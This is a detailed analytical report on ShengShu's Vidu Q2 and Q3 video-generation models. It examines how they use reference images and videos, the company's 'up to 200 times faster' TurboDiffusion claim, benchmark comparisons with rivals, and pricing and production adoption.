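Text alone can't keep the baker the same from clip to clip, because any description fits many people. "A woman of sixty with grey hair and a scar on her chin" doesn't specify the shape of her nose or the distance between her eyes. The model generates those details as it removes the noise, and the next clip starts from different noise, so it shows a different woman who fits the description. A longer description helps a little, but viewers notice differences between faces that are very hard to put into words. Reusing the same noise doesn't solve this either, since a new prompt or camera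 angle changes the result.

### Teaching the model a face, or showing it one

The first Vidu learned new subjects by fine-tuning. In their 2024 paper, Bao and colleagues used DreamBooth, which trains a model on a few pictures of one subject, paired with an invented symbol for it. They trained Vidu on pictures of a dog, then used the symbol in prompts that described the dog eating from a bowl or biting its tail. They were surprised that Vidu could animate the dog after training on only still images of it. These early experiments ran at a lower resolution than Vidu's normal output.

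Fine-tuning takes time for every new subject and leaves the developer with a separate set of learned changes to store. That is a nuisance for a studio with thirty characters, and worse for a service with millions of users. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBinder*, therefore contrast it with "tuning-free" methods, which train the model once to use references in general. A typical version works like this:

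1. The encoder compresses the photograph into a latent, as it would a frame of video.
2. The system cuts this latent into tokens and adds them to the noisy tokens of the new clip. The reference tokens carry no noise, and a label marks them as a reference.
3. At each denoising step, the video tokens draw on the reference tokens through attention. *Vera* (2026), which covers videos of people, describes this as the path by which the clip picks up a person's identity.
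4. At the end, the system discards the reference tokens and decodes only the clip.

Some developers also add a language model that can interpret images and runs before the video model. *Aura* (2026) cites BindWeave, where the language model processes the prompt and pictures together and gives the video model information about who is supposed to do what.

References increase the computation needed to generate a clip, and videos add far more than images. With the compression assumed earlier, a still image at 1080p takes 8,160 tokens, and an eight-second clip takes 391,680. Four reference images would increase the attention computation by about 17%, while two five-second reference videos would make it about five times as large. This difference is probably why services accept more images than videos, although developers can shrink the references first.

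In its January and April releases, ShengShu doesn't explain how its current models use references. In April, it credited a "proprietary" capability with keeping several subjects consistent but didn't describe it. Vidu S1, the streaming model, uses a fixed reference, but it belongs to a separate line of models. Vidu customers can upload new pictures with every request, so Q2 and Q3 almost certainly take encoded references as input instead of being fine-tuned each time.

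### Why one person's features appear on another

Suppose the baker now has a scene with her brother, and the studio supplies a photograph of each. When the model generates the brother's cheek, the tokens there have to draw on his photograph and ignore hers. Attention gives reference token $i$ the weight

$w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$

where $q$ is a list of $d$ numbers that represents what the cheek token is looking for, and $k_i$ is a list that represents what the reference token offers. To simplify, take one token from each photograph. If the brother's scores 5 and the baker's scores 1, the weights are 98% and 2%, and the cheek is his. If hers scores 4.6, the weights are 60% and 40%, and the brother gets a cheek that is partly his sister's.

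The scores are likely to be close because both tokens show a cheek in similar light, and the two people may look alike. The model has to use the prompt to choose between them, but nothing in the photographs identifies which one shows "the brother". Li and colleagues trace the problem to this missing link between phrases and pictures. In one of their examples, an elderly man gets the face of a different person in the scene. Objects and animals can also blend, as when a teapot merges with a cup or a cat with a dog.

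A more specific prompt helps. In *Phantom* (2025), the model confused the faces of a family of three having a meal until the prompt distinguished them by age and clothing. This works only if the training captions also describe each person separately, so *Phantom* uses such captions and has a second model rewrite users' prompts.

MultiBinder makes the link before video generation starts. One module matches each phrase with features from the right photograph, and a language model then works out each subject's role in the scene. To test it, Li and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with two to four subjects each and had an AI model judge which reference each generated figure resembled. Their purity score is

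$S = 1 - \frac{\bar H_{\text{row}} + \bar H_{\text{col}}}{2}$

where the two $\bar H$ terms measure how evenly each figure's resemblance spreads over the references, and how evenly each reference spreads over the figures. In a scene with two people, $S$ is 1 if each figure looks like exactly one reference and 0 if each looks equally like both. A 90–10 split gives 0.53.

MultiBinder scored 74%, the commercial model Kling 1.6 scored 70%, and the open models ranged from 46% to 65%. However, the score would miss a complete face swap between the baker and her brother, because both figures would still be "pure". Li and colleagues partly address this with a second score, for which another AI model checks the frames against the references for mistakes.

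*MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two further kinds of failure. In identity splitting, the studio supplies three views of the baker and the clip shows three different women. In the other, the model copies the reference too literally, keeping the pose and lighting of the baker's photograph, so she looks pasted into the scene. A pasted face scores high on simple similarity measures because it closely matches the original. The benchmark therefore multiplies the similarity score by a factor between 0 and 1 for how naturally the subject fits in.

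### Q2 Reference-to-Video Pro

Q2 Pro accepts two videos and four images in one request, according to the January release. Users can take people, scenes, actions, expressions, effects and textures from them. JAI Portal, an online service that offers the model, gives slightly different limits. Its *Vidu Q2 Reference to Video Pro* lists up to seven images or two videos, and clips of two to eight seconds at up to 1080p. Both may be right if the image limit drops when the user adds videos.

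The more unusual part of the release is editing. ShengShu says users can add, remove or change elements "without regenerating an entire sequence". Suppose the studio has a finished six-second shot of the baker walking along a station platform in a red coat, and the director now wants the coat green. The studio uploads the shot as a video reference and a photograph of the green coat as an image reference, then asks for the replacement in the prompt.

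A model can handle this in at least two ways. It can regenerate the whole shot, with most tokens copying the same place and moment in the original. Only the tokens in the area of the coat take their colour and buttons from the photograph, while following the folds and movement of the original red coat. The model copies the platform closely, but small details may change. Alternatively, the system can mark the area of the coat, generate only that area and keep everything else from the original. The platform then stays unchanged, but the coat's reflection in the train window will stay red unless the system marks that too.

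ShengShu doesn't say which method Q2 Pro uses. Only the second avoids regenerating the sequence, but with either one, the director doesn't have to start again with a new prompt and hope for a similar walk.

The most detailed test of Q2 Pro comes from a competitor. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) compares it with two Kling models and ByteDance's own. One measure is how closely the result matches the reference, on a scale from 1 to 5:

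| What the user supplies | Vidu Q2 Pro | Kling O1 | Kling 3.0 Omni | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a subject | 1.91 | 2.71 | 2.55 | 3.18 |
| Video of a subject | 2.00 | Not supported | 2.50 | 3.35 |
| Video of a movement | 1.14 | 1.68 | 1.97 | 2.64 |
| Image or video of a style | 1.85 | 1.84 | Not supported | 2.37 |
| Video to edit | 2.58 | 3.03 | 2.71 | 3.79 |

Q2 Pro's score for movement is near the minimum, so its clips hardly resembled the movement in the reference. For edits like the green coat, ByteDance Seed also rated how well each model preserved the rest of the shot. Q2 Pro scored 2.22 and Seedance 2.0 scored 3.75. All the models sometimes ignored the requested change or altered something else, so the coat might stay red, or another passenger's scarf might turn green.

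ByteDance chose the tasks and had an obvious interest in the result. The samples also seem small, since some of the paper's percentages fit groups of 20 or 33 clips. But ByteDance had less reason to favour Kling over Vidu, and Kling O1 clearly beat Q2 Pro when given images of a subject. Q2 Pro slightly outscored both Kling models in overall motion quality and in following the prompt.

Yicai's test of the earlier Q2 in October 2025 was more favourable. Zhang asked for a battery on a conveyor belt, a yellow robot arm with the logo of its maker, Siasun, and a screen with Chinese text. Q2 combined them correctly, while Veo 3.1 got the text wrong and Sora 2 replaced the logo with Nissan's. This was only one prompt, but it suggests that Q2 could keep several objects distinct, as ShengShu had promised.

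### "Anything", and the world's first

ByteDance Seed divides the use of references into 22 tasks and counts 13 that Q2 Pro supports, covering subjects, movement, style and editing. By this count, Q2 Pro can't continue an existing video or copy a visual effect from one. But ShengShu lists effects among the things a user can reference, so either the companies define the task differently or one of them is wrong.

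It is also unclear whether sound can serve as a reference. The January release mentions only images and videos. One of ByteDance Seed's tables lists Q2 Pro as accepting a sound recording together with a picture of a subject, but another lists it as not accepting this combination. If ShengShu meant that almost anything visible can serve as a reference, the claim is a reasonable description of what users may upload, but less so of the resulting video, given the score for movement.

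The "world's first" claim is harder to defend. Kling O1 supports ten of the 22 tasks, including combining a movement from a video with a subject from an image, and editing a video using a picture. Q2 Pro supports all ten and adds three: subjects from a video, subjects from a video with sound, and subjects from a picture with a recording. Two of those three need sound support, which the tables disagree about. Unless Kling added most of its ten tasks after January, Q2 Pro was a modest extension of what Kling O1 already did.

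Researchers also had the idea earlier. VACE, an open model from 2025, combines video creation and editing and brings many kinds of input into one format. Li and colleagues cite another 2025 paper that presents MAGREF, a method for "Any-Reference Video Generation". The much smaller claim that ShengShu was the first company to sell this combination of inputs may still be true.

### Reference Hub

Reference Hub lets users start from material that someone else has prepared, called "subjects". If the director of the station scene wants a slow circling camera but has no footage of one, the Hub may have a subject for it. The Hub launched with more than 200 subjects in eight categories: camera movement, composition, narrative structure, visual style, scene design, character performance, abilities and mood.

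A short video can demonstrate a camera movement, but it is less clear how a reference can specify a narrative structure or a mood. The Hub's subjects may include a written prompt as well as images or videos, but ShengShu doesn't explain what a subject contains. The Hub began as a small catalogue, with an average of about 25 subjects in each category, and its value depends on how much users add to it. ShengShu calls it the first "subject-based creation community", but the claim means little because the category is so specific.

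A studio can also save its own characters for later use. Machine Heart, a Chinese AI news site, did this for a short film about a company that judges its employees by how many AI tokens they use. It generated a picture of the main character, saved it with a voice in Vidu's subject library, and selected that character for each new clip. To keep the room consistent as well, it used the last frame of one clip and the first frame of the next as references. BestHub's summary of the article, *Vidu Q3 Review* (not the AIAI.com review of the same name), describes the results as stable but doesn't give the number of attempts. The article also reads more like a promotion than a test.

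### Q3 Reference-to-Video

Q3 got a reference function on 13 April 2026, according to Machine Heart. Users can combine subjects, environments, costumes, props and visual styles, and the clip comes with sound. WaveSpeedAI's *Vidu Q3 Reference To Video* lists one to four reference images, clips of up to 16 seconds and resolutions from 360p to 1080p, but doesn't mention reference videos. If that listing is complete, Q3 doubled the length of Q2 Pro's clips but couldn't do the green coat edit, at least through this reseller.

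ShengShu advertised six kinds of visual effect: particle systems, fluid simulation, dynamic motion, camera movement, transitions and lighting. In ordinary film production, the first two are programs that calculate how sparks or water would move. A diffusion model produces something that looks similar without that calculation, and ShengShu doesn't claim to have added a simulator. The first Vidu could already produce camera movement and transitions. ShengShu also advertised five kinds of sound: ambient sound, sound from movement, atmospheric layers, foley (everyday noises) and cues that express emotion. These overlap a good deal, and footsteps, for example, could be foley or sound from movement.

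The April release also reports that Q3 came first in the first global reference-to-video ranking from SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that tests AI models. Machine Heart adds that Q3 led in tasks with one reference image and in tasks with several. Neither account includes the scores, the rival models or the method. Those details matter because a first edition may cover only a few models, and a lead over Seedance 2.0 would mean much more than a lead over Kling O1. The release is also unreliable about rankings, since it says Q3 was first in the world with Artificial Analysis at launch, while ShengShu's own January release said second.

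Seedance 2.0 is the natural comparison, since ByteDance released it in China only about a week after the January announcement:

| | Vidu Q2 Pro | Vidu Q3 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference images | 4 with videos, possibly 7 without | 1 to 4 | Up to 9 |
| Reference videos | 2 | None listed | Up to 3 |
| Reference recordings | None in the release | None listed | Up to 3 |
| Longest clip | 8 seconds | 16 seconds | 15 seconds |
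| Highest resolution | 1080p | 1080p | 720p |

Seedance accepts many more references, and Q3 offers a higher resolution. For a drama, the biggest difference may be Seedance's reference recordings, which let a studio give the baker a particular actor's voice. Seedance doesn't do this very well yet. In ByteDance's own test, when given both a picture and a recording, it scored only 2.37 out of 5 for matching them. Vidu's subject library can also attach a voice to a character, and the newer Vidu Q4 Preview, which ShengShu opened in October 2026, accepts reference recordings.

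An independent test, dantaylorwatt's *AI video supertest*, used a picture of three men, all apparently the tester, and the prompt "These 3 British men discuss the weather". Since the faces were alike, the models had to track the speakers by position. PixVerse V5.5, LTX-2 Pro and Grok Imagine struggled to give each man the right lines. Q3 and Seedance 2.0 avoided the problem by cutting to each speaker in turn. The accents were decent, but Q3's lip-sync was "a bit off". That suggests Q3 attempts lip-sync, contrary to AIAI.com's review, but doesn't always get it right. Cutting between speakers is a sensible way to film a conversation, but it wouldn't help a director who wants two characters to argue in the same shot.

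## The claim of generation up to 200 times faster

ShengShu's "up to 200 times" figure was measured on another company's model. It comes from TurboDiffusion, a set of methods for speeding up video generators that ShengShu and Tsinghua University's TSAIL Lab released in December 2025. The researchers tested it on versions of Wan, Alibaba's family of open models, that make silent clips. Their best result was a speedup of 199 times, for five seconds of video on one graphics card. ShengShu cited the figure in January as an example of its research but did not say that Q3 uses TurboDiffusion.

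### Four ways to save work

In *TurboDiffusion* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues combine four techniques, most of which they or their co-workers had published separately. Three of the paper's eight authors list ShengShu as an affiliation.

The largest saving comes from taking fewer denoising steps. The original Wan model runs its network 100 times for each clip, while TurboDiffusion needs only three runs. *SparkDiffusion* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival method, explains the 100 runs as 50 steps with two runs each, one with the prompt and one without, for classifier-free guidance.

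An ordinary model can't simply take three big steps, because the direction it predicts is only accurate for a short distance. TurboDiffusion therefore uses distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the results of the original "teacher" in fewer steps. Its distillation method, rCM, has two training goals:

- Consistency: from any two neighbouring points on the teacher's path from noise to video, the student should predict the same finished clip. Once it can do this, it can jump most of the way in one step.
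- Distribution matching: the student makes clips of its own, and training pushes them towards the kind of clip the teacher would make.

The two goals offset each other's weaknesses. *TurboT2VA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested each separately on a different model. Consistency alone produced varied but poor clips, while distribution matching alone produced polished clips that looked too much alike.

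The second technique, Sparse-Linear Attention (SLA), reduces the computation needed for attention, which grows with the square of the number of tokens. Most pairs of tokens are barely related. For a patch of the retriever's ear, the same ear a moment earlier is far more relevant than a distant corner of the meadow. SLA groups the tokens into blocks, estimates which blocks are most relevant to each other, and calculates exact attention for only the top 10%.

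To keep some information from the rest, SLA adds a cheap approximation called linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every query $Q$ with every key $K$, which for $N$ tokens creates a table of $N \times N$ weights, and then applies the weights to the values $V$. Linear attention replaces those weights with a product of two separate functions, so the system can do the multiplication in a different order:

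$(\phi(Q)\,\phi(K)^\top)\,V = \phi(Q)\,(\phi(K)^\top V)$

The bracket on the right is a $d \times d$ table of numbers, where $d$ is the length of each query (often 128), so its size doesn't depend on the length of the clip. The approximation is too imprecise to replace attention entirely, but it can carry general information such as the overall lighting in the scene.

The third technique, SageAttention, does the attention calculation with less precise numbers. Models usually store each number in 16 bits, but SageAttention uses 8-bit integers, which graphics cards multiply much faster. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the system also stores a scale for each group of numbers. If the largest number in a group is 2.54, the scale is 2.54 / 127 = 0.02. The number 0.731 is then stored as 37, which stands for 37 × 0.02 = 0.74, so the error is small.

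TurboDiffusion also applies this idea to the linear layers, which process each token individually. This is called W8A8, for 8-bit weights (the numbers learned in training) and 8-bit activations (the numbers passing through the network). Each block of 128 by 128 numbers has its own scale, so an unusually large number reduces precision only within its block. Storing the weights in 8 bits roughly halves the size of the model.

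Sparse attention and distillation both need extra training. Zhang and colleagues run the two training processes in parallel, each starting from the original model, and then add both sets of weight changes to that model.

### From 4,767 seconds to 24

The 199-fold result is for the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 at 720p. The intermediate times below come from a website's reading notes on *TurboDiffusion*, which copy them from a chart in the paper:

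| Change | Time afterwards | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None (original software) | 4,767 seconds | |
| No moving of the model between memories | 3,182 seconds | 1.50 times |
| 8-bit linear layers and faster normalisation | 2,783 seconds | 1.14 times |
| 3 network runs instead of 100 | 84 seconds | 33.1 times |
| SLA with SageAttention | 24 seconds | 3.5 times |

The factors multiply to 199 because each change shortens the time left by the others. The last change saves only 60 seconds in the table, but it would have saved nearly 2,000 if it had come before distillation. Since it affects only attention, attention must have taken at least 60 of the 84 seconds.

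The first factor depends on the graphics card. At 16 bits per number, 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes, which almost fills the 32 gigabytes of an RTX 5090. The original software therefore keeps parts of the model in the computer's ordinary memory and moves them on and off the card. The 8-bit version is small enough to stay on the card. This helps anyone with an RTX 5090, but a company whose cards have more memory wouldn't have had the problem. Without this factor, the speed-up is 133 times.

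Liu and colleagues also tested TurboDiffusion on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre card with much more memory, where it cut the time from 1,757 seconds to 16, a speedup of about 110 times. This is less than 199 times partly because the original model also ran faster on the H100, with a faster version of ordinary attention. A video service like Vidu is more likely to run on data-centre cards than on consumer ones, so 110 is probably the better guide to what it could gain.

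### The 1.9-second clip

Zhang and colleagues tested four models, all with five-second clips on one RTX 5090:

| Model | Resolution | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 480p | 184 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 97 times |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | 480p | 1,676 seconds | 9.9 seconds | 169 times |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | 720p | 4,767 seconds | 24 seconds | 199 times |
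| Wan 2.2, from an image | 720p | 4,549 seconds | 38 seconds | 120 times |

Wan 2.2 gains less because it uses one model for the noisier steps and another for the rest, and the card has to switch between them.

In its February funding announcement, ShengShu Technology said that TurboDiffusion could make a five-second video in 1.9 seconds and improved efficiency "by 100 to 200 times", but it didn't name the model or the resolution. The 1.9-second result comes from the smallest model at the lowest resolution, and it is the only result with a speed-up of less than 100 times. The model with the 199-fold speed-up takes 24 seconds.

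Q3's longest clips require much more computation. Liu and colleagues describe the small model's output as 81 frames of 832 by 480 pixels, which is about 33,000 tokens with the compression assumed earlier for Q3. A 16-second clip at 1080p has 783,360 tokens. That is 24 times as many tokens and about 570 times as many pairs of tokens for attention to process, without counting any difference in model size.

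The times also leave out two stages that every clip needs: encoding the prompt and decoding the latent into frames. Leaving them out matters much more when generation takes two seconds than when it takes three minutes. If the two stages together took three seconds (an invented figure), the small model's total time would fall from 187 seconds to 4.9, and the speed-up would be 38 times instead of 97.

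Zhang and colleagues also timed a faster setting than the one they recommend. They used three steps, but they advise users to take four for consistently good quality and to keep up to 15% of the attention blocks. A fourth step alone would raise the time from 24 seconds to about 32 and lower the speed-up to about 149 times.

The measurements hold up well. Liu and colleagues ran TurboDiffusion on their own RTX 5090 and measured 2.0 seconds for the small model and 25.3 seconds for the large one at 720p.

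### What happens to the quality

ShengShu said in January that TurboDiffusion maintains quality. The paper gives little evidence for this. It shows frames from 25 clips next to frames from the original models, but no scores or human ratings. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these frames that the loss of quality is "negligible".

Liu and colleagues measured it on the large model at 720p, using VBench and VBench-2.0, two sets of automatic tests for video. They also tested how varied the clips were. They made five clips from each of 1,000 prompts, changing only the starting noise, and used two other networks to measure how much the five differed.

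| Measure (higher is better) | Original | TurboDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| VBench | 83.69 | 82.88 |
| VBench-2.0, overall | 60.20 | 57.98 |
| VBench-2.0, physics | 62.84 | 58.74 |
| VBench-2.0, human fidelity | 81.60 | 81.51 |
| Variety, first network | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| Variety, second network | 0.0252 | 0.0125 |

"Negligible" is reasonable for the overall look of a clip and for people, less so for physics, and wrong for variety, which fell by 38% on one measure and by half on the other. A director who dislikes the first version of a scene can generate another in seconds, but it is more likely to resemble the first.

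Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had a reason to show TurboDiffusion's weaknesses. But variety fell by a similar amount in FastWan, another few-step model, and by somewhat less in their own. Some loss of variety seems common in this kind of distillation.

### Faster methods in 2026

TurboDiffusion held its record for nine months at most. In September 2026, SparkDiffusion, by Liu and colleagues, generated the 480p clip in 1.3 seconds and the 720p clip in 18 seconds on an RTX 5090, which they report as a 265-fold speed-up.

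Their method has much in common with TurboDiffusion, including three steps and 8-bit numbers, but at 720p it can skip 97% of the attention blocks instead of 90%. They found that when that many blocks are skipped, ordinary training keeps reducing the model's error at each step, but the finished videos stay poor, with broken structures and flicker.

To find the cause, they replaced the sparse model with the original for five of the 50 steps. Using the original for the five noisiest steps removed most of the error in the final video, while using it for the five cleanest made almost no difference. This makes sense because the later, cleaner steps mostly add detail and can't easily correct errors such as a dog's legs being in the wrong place.

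SparkDiffusion therefore trains the sparse model only briefly before distilling it, so that distillation can correct the errors that sparsity causes. TurboDiffusion runs the two kinds of training separately, so neither can correct the other. At the same 90% sparsity, SparkDiffusion scored 59.36 on VBench-2.0, compared with 57.98 for TurboDiffusion. It was only slightly faster on the RTX 5090, but on the H100 it took 10.5 seconds while TurboDiffusion took 16.

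Several of TurboDiffusion's developers had already revised its sparse attention. *SLA2* (2026) identifies two flaws in SLA: it chooses the important blocks by a rule of thumb, and its way of combining exact and linear attention doesn't quite match how full attention splits into the two. The new version learns which blocks to keep. It skips up to 97% of all blocks and makes attention 18.6 times faster.

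In its launch material, ShengShu Technology (2025) credited the original SLA with making attention another 17 to 20 times faster on top of SageAttention. TurboDiffusion keeps 10% of the blocks, which can make attention at most about ten times faster, so the higher figure presumably comes from a different setting.

### Does Vidu use it?

The best evidence for the claim is one example from the same December release. ShengShu said that its Vidu model used to take about 900 seconds to generate an eight-second clip at 1080p and now took about eight, a speed-up of roughly 112 times. It didn't specify the version of Vidu or the hardware, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Q3 reached customers five weeks later, so the example could refer to Q2 or to an unreleased model.

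ShengShu's 900 seconds are more likely the time an unoptimised model took, perhaps on a single card as in the paper, than the time customers had been waiting. Even the first public Vidu needed only about 30 seconds for a four-second clip.

Vidu appears to use parts of the method. ShengShu lists Vidu among the products that have adopted SageAttention, and its streaming model, Vidu S1, needs only three denoising steps for each piece of video. Q3 Turbo might be a few-step version of Q3, which would fit its lower arena score. But "turbo" is a common name for a faster model, and ShengShu could have sped up Q3 Turbo in other ways, such as by making it smaller.

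Native audio is another reason for caution, because the TurboDiffusion paper covers only silent models. Researchers from the same Tsinghua group and elsewhere did not publish a version for sound and picture together, TurboT2VA, until August 2026. Yang and colleagues tested it on LTX-2. For a clip of about five seconds at 1,792 by 1,024 pixels, it cut the time on one Nvidia H20, a data-centre card, from 318.74 seconds to 5.83, making it 55 times faster, again excluding decoding.

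The gain is smaller partly because LTX-2 starts from 40 steps and TurboT2VA takes four. TurboT2VA also keeps 30% of the attention blocks and leaves the attention between sound and picture exact. Sound made training harder too, because the video part of the error tended to outweigh the audio part, so Yang and colleagues had to balance the two. Small mistakes in the audio could also spoil the timing.

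In tests at a lower resolution, the faster model had a smaller timing error than the original (0.388 versus 0.617), but its audio quality score fell from 4.90 to 4.49. If Q3 uses a similar method, its speed-up is probably closer to 55 times than to 200, though longer clips leave more attention computation to cut.

### Model time and waiting time

Generation is only part of the time a customer waits for a clip. The request may first sit in a queue. The service then checks and perhaps rewrites the prompt, encodes it, generates the latent, decodes the latent, packs picture and sound into a file and sends it. If the queue takes 30 seconds and everything else except generation takes another ten, making generation 100 times faster, from 100 seconds to one, cuts the total wait from 140 seconds to 41, a factor of about 3.4.

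The company could instead use the saving to serve more customers on the same cards, lower the price or run a larger model, in which case customers would wait as long as before. It can also shorten the wait by splitting one clip across several cards, without improving the method.

Artificial Analysis measures how long customers' software has to wait for a video. Its *Video Model Comparisons* used a five-second clip at 720p, or the closest setting a model offered, as the standard test in November 2026. The firm also shows how much the time varies between requests and how it changes from month to month. In June, it was timing Vidu Q2 at 1080p, so times from before and after the test changed aren't comparable.

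ShengShu said in February that these measurements showed Q2 to be the fastest "commercial-grade" model in the world, but it gave no time in seconds and didn't define "commercial-grade". Q2 may have been fast before TurboDiffusion, so its ranking is weak evidence that TurboDiffusion sped it up. A sudden drop in Q2's generation times around December 2025, with the test settings unchanged, would be much better evidence. For Q3, the fairest test would be to time a 16-second 1080p clip with sound, from request to finished file.

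## Production use: price, adoption and labelling

Businesses pay for Vidu, but most of the customers ShengShu names are software companies that offer the model to their own users. No studio or advertiser seems to have published how much money and labour a finished work made with Q3 took. ShengShu's claim that Vidu is ready for production therefore depends mostly on totals that the company itself reports. By October 2026, Q3 cost slightly less than the typical model, but viewers preferred several cheaper models to it.

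Production use here means work that someone pays for, revises and publishes, as opposed to trial clips. The studio making the baker drama is running a trial when it checks whether Q3 can show the baker walking along a platform. The work becomes production when the studio changes her coat because the client dislikes it and still releases the episode on time.

The best evidence would be a studio's own records of how many clips it generated for each one it kept, how many hours people spent on prompts and repairs, and what the episode would have cost otherwise. A second series from the same studio would also be a good sign, since the studio presumably found the first one worthwhile.

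### What the totals count

The four figures ShengShu Technology gave in the January release cover every Vidu model since April 2024. Q3 had then been available for three days, so readers can learn almost nothing about Q3 from these figures.

| Figure | What it probably counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40 million creators | Accounts | How many people came back, or ever paid |
| More than 10,000 developers and enterprise customers | Buyers of access for their own software or staff | How much each one spends |
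| More than 500 million videos | Every clip generated, including rejects | How many clips anyone used |
| Over 70% of output from commercial projects | Unclear | How ShengShu decides what is commercial |

The first and third figures give an average of about 12 clips per creator over 21 months. Use is surely very uneven, with many people trying Vidu once and a much smaller group using it constantly.

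The 70% figure would be the strongest evidence of production use if it excluded clips that consumers make in business customers' apps, but ShengShu hasn't said whether it does. The figure implies at least 350 million commercial clips, an average of 35,000 for each of the 10,000 business customers if they made all of them. That is a lot for a fashion brand but not for an app with millions of users. When someone animates a holiday photo in such an app, the app's owner pays ShengShu for the clip, so ShengShu could reasonably count it as commercial output even though nobody will revise or publish it.

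Kling AI, Kuaishou's video service, reported over 60 million creators, more than 600 million videos and over 30,000 enterprise users for December 2025. Vidu was therefore not far behind in videos but had about a third as many business customers. Kling also disclosed revenue running at $240 million a year.

Chowdhry's *ShengShu Technology* (2026), an article for the business site Pulse 2.0, repeats the company's statement that its users and revenue both grew more than tenfold in 2025. ShengShu has not given the underlying figures, so the size of its user base and revenue can't be determined from this growth rate.

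### The named customers

The January release lists three customers. PhotoGrid, a photo-editing app, has built Vidu into its main product. Pollo AI, which gives users access to AI video tools, had trouble with synchronisation, so it used Vidu to turn images into clips with sound. Odin, a fashion brand, used Vidu to let shoppers see clothes on a person without trying them on.

Only Odin is outside the software business, and its virtual fitting room is very different from a short drama. ShengShu also says production teams have used Vidu in "long-form narrative projects", but doesn't name the teams or the projects.

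ShengShu Technology's February funding announcement has a longer list, which includes eight international clients: Pollo AI, PhotoGrid, OpenArt, Hubx, Fal.ai, Eachlabs, Freepik and GensPark. Most of them, again, offer AI tools or access to AI models. The game companies on the list, including Lilith Games and 37 Interactive Entertainment, are closer to production use. ShengShu says they use Vidu for advertising and to generate scenes, but it doesn't identify any of the advertisements.

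A company that builds Vidu into its own app needs the service to work every day at a predictable price, so these customers' business suggests that Vidu is reliable as a service. It doesn't show whether a director can get the right performance out of the model, which the app's owner may never need to know.

More companies have started selling Q3 since January. By April, Alibaba Cloud offered it through Model Studio, its service for developers, according to ShengShu Technology. Huawei Cloud followed in June, according to Securities Times' *生数科技多模态视频生成大模型Vidu Q3上线华为云* (2026). This makes Q3 easier for Chinese companies to buy, but neither cloud provider has said how many have bought it.

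A finished example would help ShengShu most in animation. In March, at the SXSW festival, the company presented what it called the first AI solution for producing animated series, based on Q3. ShengShu Technology (2026) said this was needed because, with current tools, characters may change appearance, scenes may not match from shot to shot, and sound often fails to fit the performance. These are the problems a series producer would worry about most. The company wanted to help creators move from "visually impressive AI demos" to stable production, but it had already presented Vidu as ready for production six weeks earlier.

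Machine Heart's short film, made with Vidu's subject library, is the closest there is to a documented production, but there is no record of how many hours it took.

### What a finished minute costs

Resellers charge for Q3 by the second. Cloudflare lists these prices for Q3 Pro, from which the cost of a clip follows:

| Resolution | Per second | 16-second clip | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540p | $0.05 | $0.80 | $3.00 |
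| 720p | $0.125 | $2.00 | $7.50 |
| 1080p | $0.15 | $2.40 | $9.00 |

A studio could save money by testing ideas at 540p, which costs a third as much as 1080p. But regenerating a good draft at 1080p probably won't give a sharper version of the same clip, because the larger video starts from different random noise and the model is likely to produce a different performance.

The price per second doesn't rise with clip length, although the attention computation per second does. By the earlier estimate, a 16-second clip needs about ten times as much attention computation as a five-second one, but it costs only 3.2 times as much. Either ShengShu earns less on its longest clips, or Q3 avoids much of that computation.

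Artificial Analysis lists each developer's direct price for one minute of 1080p video at default settings. It listed Q3 Pro at $9.60 in June 2026 and at $7.20 by late October.

These are prices for raw output, and a studio throws some of that away. If $P$ is the price of a minute and $u$ is the share of the footage that the studio can use, a finished minute costs

$C = \frac{P}{u}$

At the October price, that gives:

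| Usable footage | Footage per finished minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 minute | $7.20 |
| Half | 2 minutes | $14.40 |
| A quarter | 4 minutes | $28.80 |
| A tenth | 10 minutes | $72.00 |

The rate of one usable take in four is an assumption. Nobody has published a reliable rate for Q3, and it would be very different for a quiet landscape than for an argument between two people.

Clip length also affects the share of clips that are usable. If every four-second stretch of video has an 80% chance of being free of serious faults, and the faults are independent, a four-second clip is usable 80% of the time but a 16-second clip only 41% ($0.8^4$). At Cloudflare's 1080p price, 16 usable seconds would cost about $5.86 as one long clip and $3.00 as four short ones, so generating clips at ShengShu's advertised 16-second limit isn't necessarily cheapest. The long clip may be worth the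 extra $2.86 because it has no joins and the model can keep the baker's face consistent throughout. An editor could also rescue the good part of a failed long clip.

These sums are small compared with wages. If an editor earns $30 an hour and spends two hours on each finished minute, the labour costs $60, about twice the generation bill when one take in four is usable. Both the wage and the hours are invented, but neither is high. Halving the editor's work would save this studio $30 per finished minute, compared with $14.40 from halving Q3's price.

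### Q3's price against its rivals

On the October list, Q3 Pro was the joint eighth-cheapest of 22 models with a price. In June it had been 13th of 20. Some of the prices on the two dates:

| Model | June, per minute | October, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| Seedance 2.0 | No public price | $22.45 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | $20.16 | $10.08 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni Pro | $16.80 | $8.40 |
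| **Vidu Q3 Pro** | **$9.60** | **$7.20** |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $9.00 | $7.20 |
| PixVerse V6 | $6.90 | $6.90 |
| MiniMax H3 | Not yet released | $4.80 |
| Vidu Q3 Turbo | Not listed | $3.90 |
| FLUX 3 Max | Not yet released | $2.55 |

The June list covers clips made from text and the October list covers clips made from an image, which might explain some of the price changes. But Veo 3.1 and PixVerse V6 cost the same on both lists, so most of the price changes for other models are probably real cuts.

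Q3's price cut was modest compared with Kling's. Kling 3.0 Pro cost more than twice as much as Q3 in June, but only 40% more by October. Q3 also had cheaper competitors in June. Grok Imagine, at $4.20 a minute, and the standard Sora 2, at $6.00, were nearly level with it in the arena.

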